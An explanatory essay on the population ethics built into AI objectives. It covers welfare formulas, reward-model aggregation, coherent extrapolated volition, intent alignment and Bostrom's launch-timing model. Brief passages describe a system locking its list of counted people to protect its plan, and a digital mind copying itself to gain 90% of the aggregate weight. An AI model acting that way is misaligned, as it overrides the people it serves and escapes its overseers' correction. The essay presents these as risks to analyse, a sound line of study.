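# Population ethics hidden in AI objectives and preference aggregation

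## What a population axiology is, and how an objective comes to contain one

A population axiology is a rule that ranks outcomes containing different numbers of people, or different people, as better or worse. Anyone who wants to judge a family policy, a climate target or spending to reduce the risk of human extinction needs one, because all of these affect who will live as well as how well people live. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick discussed how far utilitarians should want a population to grow. The modern debate began later, with Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) surveys the resulting views.

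An AI system's objective is a formula that scores its options, and training or planning pushes the system towards the option with the highest score. Some of those options change how many people will exist. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives the example of software that helps a health service allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. Such software trades off the lifespan, quality of life and fertility of many people, even if nobody wrote the trade-offs down. An objective that scores options leading to populations of different sizes also ranks those populations, so it contains a population axiology.

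### Where a rule for a fixed group runs out

Suppose an AI system draws up plans for a settlement of 100 people. Each plan gives every settler a level of welfare, where 0 marks a life that is neither worth living nor not worth living. As long as every plan concerns the same 100 people, maximizing the sum and maximizing the average rank the plans the same way, because the average is the sum divided by 100. Subtracting 2 points per settler doesn't change the ranking either, because it lowers every plan's total by 200.

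Once a plan can add people, these rules can rank outcomes differently, and their agreement about the fixed group does not settle which one to follow. For an outcome with n people and average welfare w̄, any score of the form g(n) × w̄ + h(n), with g positive, ranks outcomes of equal size exactly as total welfare does. Infinitely many rules therefore agree about every fixed population but differ on how to compare populations of different sizes. The philosopher Hilary Greaves likewise notes in *Population axiology* that a theory for fixed populations corresponds to a whole class of theories for variable ones.

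Economists often avoid hard comparisons between people by asking only whether a change makes someone better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement). That test compares each person's position in two outcomes, but somebody who exists in only one outcome has no position in the other. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, proposed two repaired versions of the test, but they differ in how they treat potential people who are not born. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) concludes that the ordinary Pareto test seems almost useless for choosing a population size.

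A person can leave the comparison open, but an objective that assigns one number to every option ranks every pair. Either one option gets a higher number, or the numbers are equal and the options are ranked as equally good. Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human feedback instead of writing it by hand doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking.

### Four ways to fill the gap

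The plans can be compared in a spreadsheet with a row for every person who might ever live in the settlement and a column for every plan. Each cell holds the person's lifetime welfare under that plan, or is blank if the plan does not bring them into existence. A programmer who wants to add up or average a column has to handle the blanks somehow, and the four main views in population ethics correspond to four ways of doing so. In the formulas, wᵢ is the lifetime welfare of person i, n is the number of people who exist in the outcome, w̄ is their average welfare and V is the outcome's score.

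| View | Score | Treatment of the blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Total | V = w₁ + … + wₙ = n × w̄ | enter 0 |
| Average | V = (w₁ + … + wₙ) / n = w̄ | enter the average of those who exist |
| Critical-level | V = (w₁ − c) + … + (wₙ − c) = n × (w̄ − c) | enter a fixed positive level, c |
| Person-affecting (simplest form) | V = sum of wᵢ over the people in group E | delete every row outside E |

Let N be the number of rows. If every blank in the last column holds c, the column adds up to the welfare of the n existing people plus c × (N − n), which equals n × (w̄ − c) + c × N. Since c × N is the same for every plan, it does not affect the ranking. If every blank holds w̄, the column adds up to N × w̄, and the ranking follows the average. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* describes the same correspondence, in which a fixed value for non-existence leads to critical-level rules and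 a variable value leads to average-type rules. As Tarsney and Thomas (2020) point out in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, the total view is the special case in which c is zero.

Person-affecting views are a looser family. They all hold that adding happy people is not in itself an improvement, but they differ on who belongs in E. Presentism includes only people alive at the time of the choice, while necessitarianism includes only people who will exist whichever option is chosen. Other person-affecting views do not add up welfare at all. One minimizes the total amount by which people fall short of the best life available to them, and another treats populations of different sizes as incomparable.

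### Four plans for a settlement

Suppose the AI system now has four plans to choose from. Plan 1 adds nobody and keeps the 100 settlers at welfare 10. Plan 2 lowers the settlers to 9 and adds 100 new people at 14. Plan 3 lowers the settlers to 9.5 and adds 900 people at 6. Plan 4 lowers the settlers to 5 and adds 99,900 people at 1. In this example, nobody else exists at any time, and the critical level is 2.

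| Plan | Population | Existing people only | Average | Critical level 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 at 10 | **1,000** | 10 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 at 9, 100 at 14 | 900 | **11.5** | 1,900 | 2,300 |
| 3 | 100 at 9.5, 900 at 6 | 950 | 6.35 | **4,350** | 6,350 |
| 4 | 100 at 5, 99,900 at 1 | 500 | 1.004 | −99,600 | **100,400** |

A different plan wins in each column, even though the welfare figures and the AI system's skill at predicting them stay the same. Only the formula at the top of the column changes. Plan 4's rank changes the most, from first on the total view to last on the other three. Minimizing shortfalls would mean choosing plan 1, because every settler gets the best life on offer and there is nobody else who could fall short.

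### What each view offers and what it costs

The total view is attractive because, if a good life is a good thing, more good lives are better. Its main drawback is the repugnant conclusion. For any population, however well off, the total view ranks higher some other population whose members all have lives that are at best barely worth living. If a life at welfare 1 is barely worth living, the total view ranks 1,001 people at that level above the original 100 at welfare 10.

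Chappell and colleagues report that a growing number of philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, partly because intuition is unreliable about very large numbers and partly because a life barely worth living is, by definition, still good for the person who has it. They also note that a total objective need not favour crowding in practice, since resources run out and crowding can lower everyone's welfare, but this depends on circumstances. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic analysis of existential risk from AI, treats the repugnant conclusion as the expected result of giving a total objective to a system powerful enough to control population size.

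The conclusion also follows from an argument that does not assume the total view, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a step in that argument too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out the steps, which can be illustrated with a settlement of 100 people at 10. Suppose 100 others are added at 6 without harming anyone. This seems no worse, and the average is now 8. A population of 200 people who all live at 8.5 has a higher average and perfect equality, so it seems better than this mixed population. If all outcomes are comparable, it follows that 200 people at 8.5 are better than 100 at 10. Repeating the steps leads to the conclusion that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than the original 100.

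The average view avoids the conclusion because no number of extra people makes up for a lower average. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate how sharply it differs from the total view with a choice between raising ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 and creating new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better if they number more than about 6.7 billion, whereas on the average view it is never better. But the average view can also rank adding miserable people above adding happy ones, an implication that philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Adding one person at −10 to the original 100 settlers lowers the average to about 9.8, while adding 100 people at 6, all with lives well worth living, lowers it to 8, so the average view ranks the miserable addition higher.

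A positive critical level also avoids the repugnant conclusion as stated, because lives below the level count against an outcome. But it still implies a close variant, with lives barely above the critical level in place of lives barely worth living. With the level at 2, a settlement of 44,000 people at 2.1 would score 4,400 and beat plan 3. The view also has its own sadistic conclusion, since adding 100 people at welfare 1 counts for −100, whereas adding one person at −10 counts for only −12. Greaves describes the resulting dilemma, in which raising the level makes the crowded outcome more tolerable, because everybody in it has a fairly good life, but makes the sadistic verdicts worse.

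Person-affecting views rest on an intuition that the philosopher Jan Narveson put as "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) shows how much this intuition matters with a case in which the Earth will painlessly vaporize next year unless everybody now alive accepts a period of suffering slightly worse than a painless death. The obvious reading of Narveson's slogan implies that people should accept annihilation, whereas the principle that more good lives are better implies that they should endure almost anything to secure a thousand further generations.

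The drawback of deleting the newcomers' rows is that the score then ignores how badly their lives go. If plan 2's newcomers lived in torment, at −14, while the settlers rose from 9 to 9.1, the score for existing people would still go up, from 900 to 910. Many defenders of the view respond by counting bad new lives but not good ones, and they then have to explain the asymmetry.

Necessitarianism can also reverse its ranking of two plans when another option is removed. Suppose that plan 2's 100 newcomers would also be among the newcomers in plans 3 and 4. With all four plans available, these people do not count, and plan 3 beats plan 2 by 950 to 900. If plan 1 is removed, they exist in every remaining plan, so they count, and plan 2 beats plan 3 by 2,300 to 1,550. Presentism avoids this reversal but ignores future people even when they are certain to exist. Impossibility theorems show that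 no view avoids all problems of this sort, however carefully it is formulated.

### Welfare and preference

The numbers in the table stand for welfare, meaning how well a person's whole life goes for that person. Most objectives in economics and AI instead use preference-based utility, a number that represents what someone would choose. Welfare and utility often move together because people tend to choose what is good for them, but people also misjudge their own good and care about other things. A settler who wants the settlement to become a great city might prefer living at welfare 5 in a city of 100,000 (plan 4) to living at welfare 10 in a village (plan 1). Her utility would then be higher in plan 4, even though her life would go better in plan 1. If all 100 settlers felt as she does, adding up existing people's welfare would select plan 1, while adding up their utility would select plan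 4.

The word "utility" covers both quantities, which makes the swap easy to miss. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) criticizes AI research for this, saying that it substitutes the mathematical utility function for the different, moral notion of utility in utilitarianism. Two further differences matter when populations vary. Zero on the welfare scale represents a neutral life, while zero on a preference scale is usually a convention, and moving it can change which plan ranks highest. Also, a person who does not yet exist has made no choices, so any preference-based score for her is a guess.

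Reward models fall on the preference side of this distinction. A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs, and developers usually fit it to people's choices between pairs of outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version, in which the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers output y to output y′ increases with the difference between their scores, r(y) − r(y′). The data record which output people picked, so they reflect how well anyone's life goes only as far as the annotators considered it when choosing.

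### What "implicit" means

An objective implicitly contains a population axiology when the ranking follows from its formula, whether or not the designer intended it. One can check this mathematically, without knowing the designer's moral opinions. For example, a programmer might divide a score by the number of people to keep the figures in a convenient range. This doesn't change the ranking when the settlement's population is fixed, but among the four plans it determines whether plan 4 or plan 2 ranks first.

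Reward models offer a proven case of the same kind, though it concerns voting rather than population. When annotators disagree, a single score per output has to combine their preferences somehow, and the usual fitting procedure has no explicit rule for doing so. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem showing that, if the true preference frequencies are known and every output can take any score, the fitted scores rank outputs exactly by Borda count. Under this eighteenth-century voting rule, an output ranks higher the more often it wins comparisons against randomly drawn rivals, which tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Developers can use the procedure without having heard of Borda, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly describes such training as "an implicit social choice operation". With real data and a limited model, the scores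 match Borda's rule less closely, but they still settle the disagreement one way or another.

A designer who writes an explicit parameter for population size can still get an unintended answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* proposes a general objective in which population size enters as nᵛ, with v running from 0 for an average objective to 1 for a total one. If each settlement plan is scored as nᵛ × w̄, plan 2 wins when v is below about 0.37, plan 3 wins from there to about 0.40, and plan 4 wins above that. A designer who set v at 0.5 as a compromise between the average and the total would therefore get plan 4, with its 100,000 people.

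## Aggregating the preferences of people who exist now

A designer who doesn't want to choose among the total, the average and the other formulas can try to leave the choice to the people it affects. The designer lists the people who count, represents each person's preferences by a utility function, and has the AI system maximize a weighted sum of these functions. The sum then resolves disagreements about population size in the same way as any others. But the designer has to make the list first, and when the system's choices determine who will exist, they may also determine who belongs on the list.

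### Adding up a fixed list

The main argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a numerical scale inferred from choices between gambles. For example, if water is at 0 and coffee is at 1, then tea is at 0.5 for someone who is indifferent between tea for certain and a coin flip between coffee and water. Anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximizing the expected value of such a utility.

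A blog post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to an AI system that serves a fixed list of n people. It makes three assumptions:

1. Every person on the list, and the AI system too, has preferences that fit a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.
2. Whenever everyone on the list prefers option A to option B, so does the system.
3. There is at least one pair of options for which everyone prefers the same one.

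The system must therefore maximize the expected value of c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ, where uᵢ is person i's utility and the c's are fixed weights. Harsanyi himself replaced the last two assumptions with the single condition that if everyone on the list is indifferent between two options, so is the system.

Suppose two settlers can either take a guaranteed utility of 4 each or flip a coin that gives the winner 10 and the loser 0. Both prefer the flip, because each expects 5 from it. A system that maximizes the expected utility of whoever ends up worse off would score the flip at 0 and the guaranteed option at 4, so it would overrule them both. The post argues that any objective other than a weighted sum risks a choice that is bad for everyone, and that people who want an extra term for equality should therefore drop it.

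One reader replied with a case that challenges the first assumption instead. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants 90% turned into staples, and each would have a 30% chance of winning a fight. If a system must leave both agents at least as well off as the fight would, it has to prefer a 50–50 lottery between them to a certain victory for either side. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can rank a lottery above both of its outcomes. The theorem is still valid, but someone who cares about fair chances has a reason to reject this assumption.

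Even someone who accepts the premises has to choose the weights, and so decide how to put different people's utilities on one scale. Multiplying a settler's utilities by 1,000 changes none of her own choices, but it gives her a thousand times the influence on an unadjusted sum. The theorem also takes the list of people as given. After a reader pointed this out, the post's author added a note that the theorem assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences.

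### Coherent extrapolated volition

The "CEV" in the post's title stands for coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a very powerful AI system. Roughly, the system would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in this sense he wants box B.

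In Yudkowsky's version, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and preventing an outcome takes less agreement than bringing one about. Where people's extrapolated wishes do not agree, the system should leave the matter open. This rule differs from a plain weighted sum, and the post uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue for changing it into one.

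The 2004 proposal starts from humanity's billions "as they exist today". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, also starts from currently existing humans and explains why it leaves out other mammals, the dead and minds elsewhere in the universe. One reason is that some of them might have extrapolated wishes that humans would find horrifying. Another is that if including them is right, living humans would realize this on reflection, and the system could then include them on their behalf. The excluded groups also can't withdraw political support from the project. In Yudkowsky's original version, the first round could make such additions, for example by extending citizenship to chimpanzees, or replace the whole procedure.

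A commenter on the Arbital page replied that many other lists are just as natural. People might propose equal weight for every creature whose wishes a system could extrapolate, for every human who has ever lived, or for the people who would have existed in future generations. They might also propose weighting people by their current influence. The commenter added that equal weights are an odd choice if the purpose is to avoid conflict, because they greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. *Aligned to whom?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes coherent extrapolated volition as a relatively universal answer but concedes that people could argue endlessly about its principles and tradeoffs.

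### Everyone who will ever exist

If a system aggregates the preferences of everyone who will ever exist, it can raise its score by creating beings whose preferences are easy to satisfy. Including everyone may still look like the fairest choice, since it excludes nobody for being born late.

Suppose each being's utility runs from 0, for the worst outcome by its own standards, to 1, for the best. The 100 settlers have complicated wishes, and the system can raise each of them only to 0.6. It can also build simple digital minds that want only for a certain lamp to stay lit, and each has a utility of 1 while the lamp is lit. A settler uses as much energy as 90 of these minds, and the settlement can power either 9,900 minds or 100 settlers and 900 minds.

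If the system keeps the settlers and adds 900 minds, the sum is 960. If it lets the settlers die early, so that they contribute 0.1 each, and builds 9,900 minds, the sum is 9,910. Using an average instead doesn't protect the settlers, because replacing them also raises the average, from 0.96 to 0.991. Giving the settlers extra weight doesn't help much either. If each settler counted for 100 times as much as a mind, replacement would still have the higher sum, 10,900 to 6,900, and more energy for more minds could outweigh any fixed advantage.

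Like the total view, this objective favors larger populations, but it adds up satisfied preferences rather than welfare. The lamp minds may have no good experiences, so someone who accepts the total view of welfare could still regard this replacement as a disaster.

### Whoever exists at each moment

A designer could instead let the list change with the population, so that the system always serves whoever exists at the time. The system's choices would then be inconsistent over time. For example, 100 sadists might each gain 1 from the torment of 1,000 people who don't yet exist, while each victim would lose 10. While only the sadists exist, creating victims and tormenting them scores 100. Once the victims exist, their preferences count too, and tormenting them scores 100 − 10,000 = −9,900. The system therefore creates the victims in order to torment them, then abandons the plan.

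A system that foresees this reversal can protect its plan if, before creating anyone, it makes the list impossible to update. The changing list would then become a frozen one, with only the sadists on it.

A changing list also gives people, and possibly the AI system itself, a reason to create, destroy or modify others until the combined preferences suit them, as *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* notes. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes several ways to do this. Killing rivals is the most direct. Governments have also tried to influence the make-up of future populations through fertility policy and forced sterilization, which work slowly.

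Digital minds would make it much faster. Baum writes that if AI systems counted, producing more of them could be as simple as copying software onto new hardware. Suppose the 100 settlers admit one digital mind with the same weight as a person, and it makes 899 copies of itself. Its preferences then have 90% of the weight, even though the copies add no new point of view.

### Unanimity when the list varies

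The blog post's second assumption, about unanimous preference, also depends on a fixed list of people, so like the ordinary Pareto test, it doesn't work when two options contain different people. Economists face the same problem when they ask whether the law should limit births, as in China, or whether governments should encourage them. Golosov and colleagues use these questions, among others, to motivate their work on efficiency.

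One way to repair the unanimity test is to assign every possible person a utility level for never being born. Everyone then has a utility level in every outcome, but someone has to choose the level for the unborn. Golosov and colleagues define P-efficiency, which takes this approach, and A-efficiency, which compares only the people who exist in both outcomes.

Comparing only shared members can lead in a circle. Suppose the settlers fare equally well in three outcomes, which differ only in which children exist:

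| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | not born |
| 2 | not born | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | not born | 5 |

Outcome 2 beats outcome 1 because Ben, the only child in both, does better in outcome 2. Likewise, outcome 3 beats outcome 2 because Cleo does better in it, and outcome 1 beats outcome 3 because Ada does. Every outcome loses to another, so none passes the test. But the cycle breaks if even one settler has a strict favourite among the three, because a move away from it would make that settler worse off.

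A test like this is useful only if some outcome usually passes it. In *Supplement to "Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth"*, Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007) prove that A-efficiency is "generically nonempty", meaning that at least one outcome passes in all but exceptional cases. They also construct an economy in which a negative externality (a cost that people impose on others without paying for it) can lead to too many people.

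In their main paper, Golosov and colleagues prove a version of the first welfare theorem for fertility models of the Barro–Becker type. The theorem is a standard result about when individual choices lead to an efficient outcome. In these fertility models, parents care about how many children they have and how well the children fare, so children who don't exist yet affect the calculation through the preferences of people who do.

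### The people alive now

Someone who relies on this indirect influence can add up the preferences of people alive now and keep the resulting function fixed, however the population changes later. Current-population utilitarianism is a proposal that does this, and it defines "now" as the whole period before AI transforms the world. Lamp minds and copies created later get no weight of their own. The system also has no reason to abandon its plans halfway, since its objective stays the same.

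The argument for this list is about bargaining. Only people alive around the time of an AI project can support or obstruct it, so they don't need to make concessions to anyone else. If they care about later generations, their own utility functions already reflect that.

Counting only the preferences of a fixed list of people need not freeze culture, because those people can want later societies to suit the values of whoever lives in them. Suppose today's people have the utility function U = c × x, where c stands for the values of later people and x for some feature of their society. The function never changes, but raising x increases U when c is positive and decreases it when c is negative. However, a system that finds x hard to change could increase U by changing c instead, which means steering later people towards values that suit the society they already have.

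Bargaining power alone wouldn't justify including everyone alive, because very young children and uncontacted tribes can neither help nor hinder an AI project. Arbital includes them partly because ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead, and partly because they will live in the future that the system shapes. But the second reason applies equally to people not yet born.

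### Does a fixed list make the objective person-affecting?

Eckersley suggests that learning an objective from human behaviour may already commit us to more person-affecting views, because such methods pool the preferences of existing agents. He adds that this could lead to what economists call a dictatorship of the present.

Whether he is right depends on what the existing people care about. If each person's utility is her own welfare, the sum contains only the welfare of people alive now. With equal weights, this is the presentist formula, under which plan 1 was best for the settlement. But if every settler's utility were the total welfare of everyone who ever lives there, the sum would be 100 times total welfare, and plan 4 would be best. Fixing the list of people determines whose preferences count, but those preferences can be about anything, including people who are not on the list.

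Most people probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that aligning AI with the preferences or interests of present people can lead it to take future people into account, if the present generation cares about them or has a stake in their welfare. He expects this concern to weaken for people further in the future, so he thinks it is better to start from the idea that future people have value in themselves.

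Aggregating only the preferences of people who exist now doesn't protect beings created later if the people counted don't care about them. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of humanity might vote for a rule that lets anyone with computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them. None of the voters would suffer under the rule, and he accepts that his proposal doesn't exclude this result. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and stop the system but not edit what it does.

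Arbital suggests a more elaborate check, a yes-or-no vote on the result based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the vote is no, the system tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. Newcomers would still depend on the goodwill of people who exist before them. A person-affecting formula that deletes the newcomers' rows also gives them no weight of their own, but here existing people can choose to give them some.

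### How a small weight on the total takes over

A fixed list can also produce nearly the opposite of a person-affecting view. Suppose Alice wants to maximize total welfare, Bob wants to maximize average welfare, and Charlie cares only about his own welfare. As a compromise, they build an AI system that maximizes the sum of average welfare, half of Charlie's welfare, and one trillionth of total welfare.

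In a world of 10¹⁰ people, roughly today's population, each at welfare 10, the average contributes 10 to the score, Charlie contributes 5 and the total contributes only 0.1. If the population grows to 10²⁰ at the same level of welfare, the total contributes 10⁹ and the other two terms don't change. The system would rank a world of 10²⁰ people at welfare 1, Charlie included, above the original, because the score would rise from 15.1 to about 100 million. The total (Alice's term) exceeds the average (Bob's term) once the population passes one trillion. Eckersley argues more generally that a linear weighting of the total and the average that seems sensible for the present population could leave the average with no meaningful influence once technology allows a much larger population.

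A single person can have this effect on a sum of individual utilities. Suppose 99 of the 100 settlers care only about their own welfare, while Tara cares only about total welfare. The last column of the table rescales each person's utility so that their worst plan scores 0 and their best scores 1.

| Plan | The other 99 | Tara | Unscaled sum | Scaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,990 | **99.0** |
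| 2 | 891 | 2,300 | 3,191 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 940.5 | 6,350 | 7,290.5 | 89.2 |
| 4 | 495 | 100,400 | **100,895** | 1.0 |

Without scaling, plan 4 wins easily, although it is the worst plan for 99 of the 100 people on the list. It would still beat plan 3, the runner-up, by 1,499 to 1,004 if Tara had one hundredth of the weight of each other settler. With scaling, Tara can contribute at most 1 however many people a plan creates, and plan 1 wins.

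Scaling blocks the takeover here because the other settlers have a lot to lose and greatly outnumber Tara. If 51 settlers shared her view, plan 4 would beat plan 1 by 51 to 49 even after scaling.

The result also changes if the other settlers hardly mind. Suppose plan 4 left the settlers at 9.95 instead of 5, and the options included an outcome in which nobody lives, so that everyone's scale starts at welfare 0. Compared with plan 1, the other 99 settlers would each lose 0.005 under plan 4, or about 0.5 in total, and Tara would gain about 0.99. The system would create 99,900 people at welfare 1 because one settler wanted it and the rest objected only slightly. People who want very large populations could get their way like this on distant planets that nobody else cares about. Arbital presents the same feature as an advantage of weighing strength of preference, because a small group that strongly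 opposes cruelty to animals could prevail if most people gain little from the cruelty.

Scaling also requires each person to have a best and a worst outcome. If the possible population has no limit, Tara has no best outcome, and her utility can't be scaled to fit between 0 and 1. If the limit is 10²⁰ people, her utility fits, but the difference between 100 settlers and 100,000 is close to zero on her scale. She would then have almost no influence on the choice between the four plans, however strongly she felt about it.

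### Who decides who counts

Baum calls a place on the list "standing". A designer has to decide who has standing, how to measure each individual's values, and how to combine them. The designer can't decide who has standing by asking what society values, because the answer depends on who belongs to society.

Several rules for who gets standing are defensible. One could give standing to every being that holds moral values, or only to those that exist now, leaving out past and future generations. Baum points out that designers can therefore work out which rule leads to the result they want and then defend it on principle. For example, a designer who hopes for an enormous digital population could argue, sincerely or not, that digital minds deserve standing as soon as they exist.

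Freezing the list of people who count stops anyone from gaining influence by copying minds afterwards, but people can still change the population before the freeze. In one of Baum's scenarios, one country puts its resources into building an AI system that gives standing to all current humans, while another puts its resources into weapons. The second country kills everyone in the first, and the system then follows the attackers' values. Baum thinks the general prohibition on murder would usually discourage this, but that a sufficiently powerful AI system could motivate states to take extreme measures. A rule that counts only living people provides no grounds for objecting to such an attack, so he concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard to judge it.

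Past killings affect whose preferences can be counted today. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the world's population if colonizers had not committed genocide against them, and that these peoples tend to place greater intrinsic value on future generations and on nonhumans. If he is right, adding up the preferences of everyone alive today gives future people less weight than they would have had without those killings.

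## AI systems that serve their present principals

A developer who doesn't want to write a formula for combining people's preferences can build an AI system that helps its principals, the people or organizations whose instructions or intentions it serves. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls a system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property, more specifically, intent alignment.

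An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes. If it buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, it is aligned even if she prefers oranges, though it should try to judge when to ask her. Christiano's definition covers getting a system to try to do the right thing, but not working out which thing is right, including how many people there should be. A system can therefore be intent-aligned whatever its principals think about population.

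### How people who don't exist yet enter

People who don't exist yet can't instruct an AI system, answer its questions or correct its mistakes. The settlers can correct their system the next day if it wrongly guesses that they like apples. But if it wrongly guesses that plan 4's 99,900 newcomers will have lives worth living, the newcomers can't complain until they exist, when it is too late to choose another plan. They may become principals at that point, but until then their welfare influences the system only as far as its principals want it to, or as far as the system believes they do.

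Principals can also leave the question to the system by asking for whatever is best for everyone. An intent-aligned system would then try to work out what that means for populations of different sizes, though Christiano accepts that it might fail, as a human assistant might. If the principals have never thought about population, it is unclear what they want. Christiano regards defining precisely what an operator wants as part of the alignment problem.

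### Why this differs from a person-affecting view

If principals mostly ask for benefits to themselves and people they know, their system will behave much as if it had a person-affecting objective. But intent alignment, like a fixed list of people's preferences, specifies whose wishes count and does not specify whose welfare counts, so it can lead to the opposite choice. For example, settlers who wanted very many descendants would again get plan 4, the worst plan for their own welfare.

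Principals may also be indifferent to people who will exist in any case. Suppose 50 children will be born in the settlement next year whatever the system does. If it spends a surplus on better houses, the settlers will be at welfare 10 and the children at 2. If it builds a school instead, the settlers will be at 9.9 and the children at 10. Necessitarianism counts the children because they will exist either way, so it favors the school, which gives a total welfare of 1,490 rather than 1,100. If the settlers care only about themselves, a system that serves them will improve the houses.

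Intent alignment can even leave out people who are already alive. If the system answers to a council of three, the other 97 settlers depend on the council's goodwill, just as unborn people do. Presentism and necessitarianism, by contrast, both count all 100 settlers.

### A launch decision for existing people only

The choice of whom to count matters especially when a decision could kill everyone, because extinction would also prevent every later birth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out when to launch an AI system far more capable than humans if only existing people's interests count.

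In his simplest model, the choice is to launch now or never. Without a launch, existing people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If a launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine can hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

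(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when x is below about 97%. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, x would have to be below about 33%.

The general formula also covers quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the annual risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

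x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

With a constant annual risk of death m, life expectancy is 1/m, so m₀ is 1/40 here and m₁ is 1/1,400 or 1/60. The table gives the highest risk of universal death at which launching still breaks even.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

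The formula has no term for anyone born later, so the only loss it includes from extinction is the years that existing people would otherwise have lived, an average of 40 each.

### How long existing people should wait

Waiting can make a launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, so that after t years it is p₀ × e^(−rt). Here p₀ is the initial risk and r is the rate of decline, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. With equal quality of life before and after, the launch date that maximizes life expectancy is

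t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or now, if this gives zero or less.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best date is 9.4 years away, when the risk is still about 19%. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of existing people would die during that year, and each would lose an 81% chance of a much longer life, so the gain and the loss cancel.

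In the model, slower safety progress can shorten the best wait. If the initial 50% risk falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little. If it falls by 90% a year, the best choice is to wait 1.7 years. Waits of several decades require a very high initial risk and slow progress. For example, the best wait is 35.5 years for a risk that starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year. With no progress, the model's best choice is to launch immediately even at a risk of 95%.

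Bostrom then changes the assumptions one by one. For the risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting later years at 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 if extra years also matter less to people who already have many. He also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

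Existing people also differ in how long they should want to wait. By the same formula, with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worse off shortens the wait. Medical advances that don't depend on superintelligence would lengthen it. If they raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the formula would give a wait of about 24 years.

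### Counting everyone who might live

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that safety matters far more than speed if possible future people count as well as present ones. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, could support 10²³ biological humans. Each second of delay in settling it would therefore mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

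For a utilitarian who wants to maximize total welfare, avoiding extinction matters far more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny share of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that such a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Existential risk is the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The figure follows even if the future lasts only a billion years, since one percent of that is 10 million years.

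Using a total objective in the 2026 timing model shows how much it matters whom the objective counts. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that a successful launch secures a billion years of equally good future.

| What the objective counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people's years of life | 9.4 years | 19% |
| All future welfare, with a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes until launch | about 38 years | 0.9% |
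| All future welfare, with no other risk of extinction | about 170 years | about 1 in 100 million |

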